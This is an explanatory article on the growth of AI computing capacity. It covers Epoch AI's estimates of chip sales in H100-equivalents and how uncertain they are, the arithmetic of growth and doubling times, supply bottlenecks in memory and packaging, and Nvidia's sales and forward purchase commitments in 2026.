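# Growth of AI computing capacity and the private investment that pays for it

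## What AI compute is and why laboratories buy it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The world's supply has multiplied every year since 2022. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from the research institute Epoch AI, private companies have paid for most of that growth, and chips designed by the American company Nvidia made up over 66% of the capacity in use by late 2025. Compute is also the largest cost of the AI business. At the companies whose spending Epoch AI could break down, buying and renting chips made up 54 to 62% of the total.

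*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, defines compute as specialised chips plus the data centres and electricity that run them. This definition suits a study of growth better than counting chips alone, because chips add no computing capacity until they are installed and powered.

### Units, and the size of one training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure the amount of computation in a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

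An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Others include Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. These chips are used for training and inference. Training creates a model by passing huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference runs the finished model, for paying users or for the laboratory's own research. A language model produces its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires computation. A developer therefore pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

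GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and marks the estimate as low-precision because it rests on the hardware and the duration of the run. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No chip keeps up its peak for long, since it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that training achieves 15 to 35% of peak on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed and slower connections. At 35%, one chip does this much in a day:

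9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Dividing GPT-4's total by that figure gives about 700,000 chip-days. A single H100 would have to run for some 1,900 years, or nearly 4,500 years at 15% of peak. (The specifications that NVIDIA publishes list twice the speed used here. The higher number applies only when the chip can skip half the values in a calculation because they are zero, which ordinary training does not allow.)

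GPT-4's training run took 90 to 100 days, and about 7,400 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed could have done it in that time. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta alone could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

AI chips differ too much in speed for their number to be a useful measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU is rated at about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

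The unit is based on a chip's specified peak speed, which is misleading for some work. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, and peak speed measures neither. According to a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

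Companies often disclose their electrical power, in gigawatts (GW), instead of their chip counts, and this also has to be converted into computing capacity. OpenAI's reported power roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These figures are consistent because leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, and 3 × 1.4 is 4.2.

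### Three uses of a laboratory's compute

A frontier laboratory, meaning a developer of the most capable models, spends compute on final training runs, research experiments and serving users. Largely the same machines can do all three. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute in its stock-market filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. While a chip is answering customers' questions, it is unavailable for research, including safety research.

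The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Developers have made these runs larger because more training compute has improved models in a fairly regular way over many orders of magnitude, a pattern described by scaling laws. Training xAI's Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. Training compute does not always increase from one model to the next, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

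Experiments cost far more than final training runs. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of that to the final runs of released models. The rest went on smaller-scale trials, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers disclose their R&D compute spending in stock-market documents, and final runs took 12.3% of it at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after a failed one.

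Demand for experiments should keep rising because a laboratory at the frontier has many plausible ideas, nobody to copy, and a need to find out which ideas still work at large scale. A follower can skip some of that search. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this account, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. GPT-5 is stronger evidence. Its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which would suggest falling demand if only final runs were counted, but its whole development probably used more. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

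The compute needed to serve models grows with the number of users and how much each of them uses the models. OpenAI reported more than one billion active users in July 2026. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Tasks that a model works through alone over many steps use many more tokens than a single question and answer.

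Greater efficiency can reduce the need for compute. The same essay credits better software with cutting OpenAI's serving costs by 20%. But OpenAI argues that lower prices make more work worth giving to a model, so total use rises. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that claim, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 is consistent with it. Anthropic's filing describes customer demand exceeding available compute, and according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to meet that demand, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts.

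Laboratories divide their compute between these uses differently. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference. Anthropic reported in a filing that serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. A fall in customer demand would therefore not remove most of a laboratory's immediate reasons for wanting chips, but it would remove much of the money to pay for them.

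### Who designs, makes, owns and rents the chips

Companies that design AI chips include Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and, in China, Huawei. Most of them are "fabless", meaning they have no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips on contract. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, names Taiwan's TSMC as the largest foundry. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

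Cloud companies buy the finished chips, install them in data centres, and use the capacity or rent it out. The large ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and CoreWeave is a smaller one. Meta also buys chips and owns the capacity, but mainly for its own services. Banks, bond buyers and private credit funds lend part of the money for construction and expect to be repaid with interest whether or not AI turns out to be profitable. Shareholders are not promised repayment and receive a share of any profit.

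OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others. Google DeepMind's parent owns an enormous amount of hardware, but the laboratory has to share it with Google's cloud customers and with products such as recommendation systems. Meta's laboratory is in a similar position. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumes that each of these two laboratories gets about half of its parent's compute. On that assumption, the five laboratories with the most compute together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they alone cannot account for the build-out.

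A laboratory that rents compute avoids the cost of buildings and chips and keeps some freedom to change supplier, but it has to commit money early. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it can know how many customers it will have.

The roles overlap more each year. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a laboratory and rents capacity to a competing laboratory, Anthropic. SpaceX, which now owns xAI under the name SpaceXAI, trains its own models and rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño. The company's finance chief announced the chip's first measured results in August, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

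### The chain from money to models and back

All these companies are part of one chain. Money pays for chips, which builders install in data centres with enough electricity to run them. Laboratories use this capacity to train models and run them for users. Better models earn revenue and attract capital, which pays for more chips.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI describes its growth as "a flywheel across compute, frontier research, products, and monetization" (Friar, 2026). As evidence, it reports that its compute grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Over the same years, its revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to over $20 billion. The run rate was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years.

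OpenAI's three data points, which it reported itself, are weak evidence that compute drives revenue, because they would look the same if sales came first and OpenAI rented capacity to keep up. Nobody can check Friar's belief that more compute would have brought faster growth, although Anthropic's unmet demand makes it plausible. The ratio of revenue to compute also isn't fixed across the industry. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue can evidently grow much faster than compute for a time, and presumably much slower too.

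Any of several links in this chain could be the first to limit growth. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. Electricity could be next, if grids cannot supply new sites as fast as chips arrive. Larger training runs might stop yielding enough improvement to justify their cost, or customers might not pay enough. Anthropic's quarterly revenue in 2026 rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion. That growth is very fast but slowing, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* points out that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the cost of the compute it has already committed to buy. Because laboratories order so far ahead, a shortfall in revenue could take a year or more to affect the number of chips installed.

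### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it grows g-fold a year, then after t years it is gᵗ times its starting size. It has doubled at the time T for which gᵀ = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles in 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. One that grows 3.3-fold a year doubles in 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or about 7 months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Over three years, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies a quantity by about 16, and growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies it by about 36.

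*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of the leading AI systems to a 1.6-fold yearly increase in both the number of chips and the performance of each chip. Multiplied together, these rates give 2.56-fold growth a year, or a doubling about every nine months.

The nine-month doubling time for chip sales applies to compute additions, the computing power sold or installed in one quarter or year. The compute stock, everything sold or installed up to a given date, can grow at a different rate. A doubling time also describes only the period over which it was measured. In 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT had just set off the rush for chips, additions grew roughly sixfold, doubling about every four and a half months. Extending that rate over the next two years would have overestimated additions by a factor of nearly six.

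## How much AI compute exists and how fast it is growing

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so any estimate of the world total relies on indirect evidence, mostly revenue. Epoch AI believes its chip-sales data give the most complete public picture. Those data imply that companies had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. This estimate depends on estimated chip prices and on the method used to convert different chips into H100 equivalents.

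### From revenue to computing power

Nvidia's sales are the easiest to estimate. Every quarter the company reports its revenue from "compute", which covers AI chips, servers and a little software and cloud rental. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from that revenue to a number of chips. Nvidia's managers tell investors roughly which models are selling, which makes it possible to divide the revenue among them. For each model, then:

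units sold = compute revenue × the model's share of it ÷ average price

Multiplying the units by the model's H100e rating gives the computing power sold.

One example is Nvidia's B300, an improved version of its Blackwell chips, which replaced the Hopper generation that includes the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion worth of B300s in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips. Each counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the B300 added about 1.37 million H100e that quarter.

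Price is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Figures for the H100 from news reports and analysts range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a bare chip and others are for one chip's share of a complete server. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 in 2024, and $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300.

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry such ranges through to the result. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the procedure for AMD's chips. The computer draws a random value from the range for each uncertain input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median of the results becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% becomes the interval. Epoch AI reassigns sales from fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, assuming they ran at a constant rate, and then adds up the chips of all designers.

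Other designers disclose less than Nvidia. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and orders their manufacture, so the estimate for Google starts from Broadcom's AI revenue. The price per TPU comes from the estimated cost of its parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. AMD has said that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024, but it does not normally report them separately from its other data-centre products. For Huawei, You and colleagues combine outside analysts' estimates, which vary widely, to reach a figure of about 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

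### How wrong the estimates could be

Most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two, so the true number could be roughly 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium, for which its January 2026 data include no interval. In the same data, the interval for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e, a factor of 1.4, while the interval for Google's newest TPU in that quarter spans a factor of more than three.

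Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals nearly agree, but the model counts fewer Blackwell chips, each of which is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model's estimate is about 0.9 million H100e too low, or 8% of Nvidia's total. The gap would be smaller if many of the Blackwell chips were the cheaper, slower variants, which the model does not account for.

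The close match on Hopper chips is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because the researchers adjusted the model to fit Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that they corrected an error in their code in January 2026 and found that the new estimate of Hopper chips exceeded the number Nvidia had disclosed. They then raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its previous level. The Blackwell comparison, where a 15% gap remains, is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

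Estimates of chip numbers can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2. You et al. knew of about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in two large data-centre campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic. They judged that these were about half of the total, which they put at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, based on a disclosure by Amazon, so the two campuses evidently held nearly all of the chips. Since each Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100e, the correction lowered the world total by about 0.7 million H100e, or 4%.

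Estimates of computing power can be affected more by mistakes about which chip models a company is selling than by mistakes about how many. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

The total excludes Nvidia's gaming chips, which some AI practitioners use, and its chips for self-driving cars. It also excludes chips from smaller designers and all chips sold before 2022. That last omission appears small. According to an older series from Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI chips in early 2022 could perform about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as much as 0.4 million H100s at 16-bit precision. That is only 2% of the total at the end of 2025.

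Epoch AI's total is also higher because it counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, which can be some time before they are running, and does not subtract chips that have worn out or been retired. Retirements cannot change the total much yet, because chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up only about 8% of the stock at the end of 2025.

### The total, and Nvidia's share of it

The chips in the first release of the data, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026, came to more than 15 million H100e and would by themselves draw over 10 GW at full power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published later that month add up to 18.1 million:

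| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Sold since the start of 2022 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 11.2 | 18.1 |

The last row is too low because the figures for Nvidia and Google stop around the end of October 2025 and those for AMD stop in September. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock tripled during 2025. Tripling 6.9 million gives about 20 million H100e at the end of the year, including about 13 million added that year. In the same analysis, Epoch AI found that 2.7 times as much compute was added in 2025 as in 2024, which would mean about 14 million new H100e. The two results agree within the errors described above.

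Nvidia designed 63% of the 18.1 million H100e, Google 17%, Amazon 10%, AMD 6% and Huawei 4%. The cut to the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 would by itself raise Nvidia's share to almost 66%. Epoch AI's primer on AI chips now gives a similar figure, over 66%, for late 2025. Nvidia's share therefore looks slightly larger than it did in January 2026, because information about Amazon has improved, not because Nvidia sold more chips.

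Google's chips, called TPUs, are the largest alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100e, twice as much computing power as in the previous quarter. In the January data, TPU shipments for the third quarter of 2025 were 0.8 million H100e, so the computing power shipped grew about 2.5-fold in a year. Total world sales have been growing at the same pace, so on these figures Google's growth does not yet imply a smaller share for Nvidia.

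### Why the estimated growth rate fell

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI replaced that single rate with the two already mentioned, roughly 6-fold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both estimates describe the computing power sold per quarter. (The January headline referred to total capacity, but the calculation behind it used quarterly sales.)

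The main change is in how the researchers fitted the trend. The January analysis drew a single exponential curve through every quarter since the start of 2022, so its rate blends the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed. One year of 6-fold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth have an average of

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3-fold a year

The January data already showed the slowdown. Sales in the fourth quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, but from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 they rose 4.2-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. The 90% interval around the January rate ran from 2.7 to 4.1, which excluded the rate that Epoch AI now reports for the recent period. The interval assumed a constant growth rate, so it did not account for the possibility that the rate changed partway through.

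A gap in the early data probably raised the January estimate a little as well. The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so adding them looks like growth. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of the total in early 2024, but its quarterly figures put their share of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year at about 25%. The true share was probably lower, because Amazon accounted for more than half of that 25% and Epoch AI has since cut its Amazon estimate.

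Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Juniewicz and You found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant, and they suggested it might reflect a lull between generations of chips. The January data make that explanation plausible. Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, but the total computing power of those sales rose from 0.83 to 2.37 million H100e. Almost all of the increase came from replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell chips, each of which contains two pieces of processor silicon, and from the disappearance of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules.

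Growth that depends this much on new chip generations comes in steps. By mid-2026 Nvidia had finished switching to Blackwell but had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the next generation. In the figures up to that point, a pause before Rubin would look the same as a lasting slowdown. The quarters in which Rubin sales first appear should help distinguish the two.

Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That figure is close to the new rate of 2.5 by coincidence, because it covers only Nvidia's chips, begins before the boom, and tracks installed computing capacity instead of quarterly sales. It also averages over very different years. The installed capacity of Nvidia's chips grew about 1.7-fold in the year to the fourth quarter of 2023 and 2.7-fold in the year after that. Sales grew roughly sixfold in the first of those years, but the new H100s were still few compared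 with the older A100s that customers already had. The surge in sales therefore took about a year to show up fully in installed capacity.

### How additions turn into stock

The relation between the two growth rates follows from simple arithmetic. If additions grow g-fold a year, then over the next year

growth of the stock = 1 + g × (last year's additions ÷ the stock at the end of last year)

The stock of AI compute was 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 13 million added that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 13/20, or about 2.6, in the first year. The table continues the calculation to illustrate the arithmetic. It is not a forecast, because additions may not keep growing at this rate.

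| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Stock at year end (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | |
| 2026 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 2.63-fold |
| 2027 | 81.3 | 133.8 | 2.55-fold |
| 2028 | 203.1 | 336.9 | 2.52-fold |

The stock's yearly growth settles towards 2.5-fold because the newest chips soon provide more computing capacity than all earlier chips combined. In the long run, 60% of the stock at the end of each year would be less than a year old. The stock tripled in 2025 because additions had been growing faster until shortly before, but this pace should not continue, as the older, smaller additions make up a shrinking share of the total. Epoch AI reported 2.6-fold yearly growth in November 2026, which matches the calculation for 2026 if the figure refers to the stock.

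The stock also responds slowly when additions stop growing. If additions had stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still have grown by 65% in 2026, to 33 million, and by 39% in 2027, to 46 million. A stall could take some time to notice from the total alone, so quarterly additions are the better early sign.

### What peak speed misses

H100e totals measure only peak speed, so two chips with the same peak speed count equally even if one is much better at running models. For example, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but Epoch AI counts each as one H100e. Nvidia's customers paid perhaps 10 to 20% more for the B300, which has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the earlier B200, but both count as 2.53 H100e.

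Memory matters most when a model is producing text. For every new token, the chips must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. An agent working on a long task builds up a very long record, so its chips spend much of their time fetching data while their arithmetic units sit idle. Large models are also spread over many chips, which must exchange intermediate results before the next step can begin, and faster arithmetic does little to reduce the time spent fetching or exchanging data.

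Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published on 9 November 2026, estimates how much inference each kind of chip can do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Combining the index with sales data on the number of chips of each kind gives 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for running agents, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. Capacity for running agents therefore doubles about every five and a half months, while 8-bit compute doubles in almost nine.

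Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, so each unit of 8-bit compute came with nearly twice as much capacity for agents as it had a year earlier. Chip designers have evidently been improving memory and connections faster than arithmetic. H100e totals therefore greatly understate recent growth in capacity for agent work. They are a better guide to training, which processes large batches of text at once and so uses more of a chip's arithmetic capacity. A single year's figure for one type of work is also weak evidence of a trend, and the gap would presumably be smaller for short chat answers, which need much less memory.

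Hardware comparisons also leave out software, which can make an existing machine faster. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tests hardware and software together in its InferenceX benchmark, which runs long, multi-turn coding tasks on different chips and serving software, according to *About InferenceX*. Such measurements could show whether the gains in Li's index appear in practice.

AI computing capacity can grow faster and still fall short of demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. They based it on the cost of serving Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, and concluded that a shortage was likely if the trends continued, especially for agents with long records to read. Epoch AI expected such a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models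 and move everyday users to smaller ones. The analysis came five months before the index, and capacity growth of 4.6-fold a year would relieve the shortage only if demand grew more slowly.

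## How Nvidia and other chipmakers produce AI chips

Several companies contribute to making an AI chip. Nvidia designs it, and TSMC etches the processor onto silicon wafers. Three memory makers supply the fast memory that sits next to the processor, and TSMC joins the two in a step called packaging. Server makers then build the result into racks. The scarcest of these inputs limits how fast output can grow. That was packaging from late 2024 to early 2025, and it has been memory since then.

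### From design to rack

Designing a chip doesn't require a factory, but the design determines how much memory and other inputs each chip needs. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The later B300 has 288 gigabytes, so Nvidia needs about twice as much memory to make the same number of chips. With Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping in August 2026, Nvidia also designs most of the rack. The platform combines the Rubin AI chip, a general-purpose processor called Vera, and the networking that connects them.

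TSMC then manufactures the processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon that it cuts into pieces called dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, because smartphones, PCs and networking equipment use the same kind of wafers. The production lines were busy, but a designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone company instead of waiting for a new factory. That option will become less useful as AI takes a larger share of the lines. Rubin uses the newer 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

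SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. The four designers used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025, and Nvidia's share rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% by the end of 2025. Buyers have to order long in advance. Micron's chief executive said in September 2026 that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

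In the packaging step, TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and still take 80 to 85% after a large expansion. Nvidia is also adding suppliers. In November 2026 it announced a partnership with the packaging company SPIL and disclosed an agreement with another, Amkor.

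Server makers mount the finished packages on boards and connect them in racks, typically 72 Nvidia chips to a rack. This step can be quick once the parts are available. Nvidia says its large cloud customers put Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. Epoch AI's component data cover only the chip itself, so they would not show a shortage of racks or networking equipment.

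### How memory became the limit

Epoch AI's component data begin in 2024, so they don't show which production step limited output during the surge of 2023. By late 2024, packaging was the limiting step. TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity through 2025, and the shortage shifted to memory.

The memory shortage for US designers continued after export controls cut sales to China, because Nvidia and Google were switching to chips with far more memory at the same time, and their extra demand absorbed what China could no longer buy. China had been a major buyer. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US rules closed off most of that trade.

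Memory is also the largest part of the cost of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs at the four designers rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, while processor dies stayed at 13 to 14%. Component prices are uncertain, and memory's share could have fallen from 62% to 54% in the unlikely case that every price estimate was wrong in the direction that exaggerates the rise. The four designers' total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

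The shortage will probably last for at least another year. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to continue through 2027 and reported that customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. In August, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) forecast that supply would fall short of demand at least until the end of the company's fiscal 2028, in January 2028. NVIDIA's managers said memory prices had risen more than they expected and would rise further.

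Nvidia has an interest in telling customers that supply will stay short, since that encourages early orders, but the shortage is also costing it money. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to between 71 and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, because it is absorbing higher costs on orders whose prices were already agreed. Customers will pay more later. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some have been told of price increases above 15% for AI servers.

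### Nvidia's sales in late 2026

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026. In its third quarter, which ended on 25 October, revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion and net income was $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Data centre revenue rose 110% to $107.6 billion. Nearly $20 billion of that came from Vera Rubin in its first quarter of production shipments, close to the 20% share Nvidia had predicted in August.

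Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%. That would be 12% more than in the quarter before, but because the next quarter is a week longer, revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Total revenue rose 20% in the previous quarter, so growth may be slowing, although Nvidia has been cautious in its forecasts. In August it predicted $108 billion for the October quarter, 7% less than its actual revenue.

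The largest cloud companies, which Nvidia calls hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products, 71% more than a year earlier. Other customers bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. They include industrial companies, other businesses, national AI projects and "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The hyperscalers' share of sales fell from about 69% to 56% in a year.

These figures overstate the shift away from the largest companies. Hyperscalers rent capacity from neoclouds when they cannot build fast enough, and Nvidia counts the chips in those data centres as sales to the neoclouds.

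### Orders placed years ahead

Nvidia secures its supply through contracts to buy components and reserve production capacity. These commitments were worth $119 billion at the end of April 2026, $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion on 25 October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, attributed the first increase primarily to memory in a statement quoted by Jon Peddie Research, and the company gave multi-year memory contracts as the main reason for the second. According to Tom's Hardware, the commitments fall due as follows:

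| Fiscal year | Commitments due ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | 69 |
| 2028 | 203 |
| 2029 | 92 |
| 2030 and later | 26 |

These orders can be compared with the sales Nvidia expects. The company forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, having raised its forecast from 70% in November. Fiscal 2027 revenue should come to about $424 billion if the last quarter meets the guidance, so 75% growth would mean about $742 billion. Nvidia also expects a gross margin of 72 to 73% in fiscal 2028, which means that its products would cost 27 to 28% of their selling price:

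$742 billion × 0.275 ≈ $204 billion

Nvidia's commitments for that year are $203 billion. They are this close to the expected cost of sales partly by luck, because that cost includes more than purchased parts and Nvidia will start the year with parts in stock. In the last quarter of fiscal 2027, $69 billion of commitments fall due, while the products Nvidia sells that quarter should cost only about $37 billion to make. Still, Nvidia has evidently ordered about as much as it needs to meet its forecast. Kress told analysts in August that the commitments were one reason for the company's confidence in its growth.

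The $92 billion in commitments for fiscal 2029 would support about $335 billion of revenue at the same margin, less than half of what Nvidia expects for fiscal 2028. The fiscal 2029 figure is better read as a minimum than as a forecast of falling sales, because companies add orders as a year gets closer. As recently as April 2026, Nvidia's commitments for all future years combined were far smaller than those now due in fiscal 2028 alone. Commitments in dollars are also a poor measure of the number of chips, since part of the recent increase pays for more expensive memory rather than more memory.

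If demand falls, Nvidia will have ordered too much. If revenue in fiscal 2028 merely matched fiscal 2027, Nvidia would need about $117 billion of supply but would have committed to $203 billion, leaving $86 billion of parts and reserved capacity it could not use that year. Even if the surplus became worthless, the loss would be large but survivable, equal to about four months of profit at the current rate. A longer slump would be worse, because the fiscal 2029 orders would add to the surplus.

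Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, told senior executives at a meeting in August that he was worried about how many wafers and how much memory Nvidia had committed to buy while large cloud companies were turning to other chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own support. The company expects about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI laboratories whose purchases it is helping to finance.

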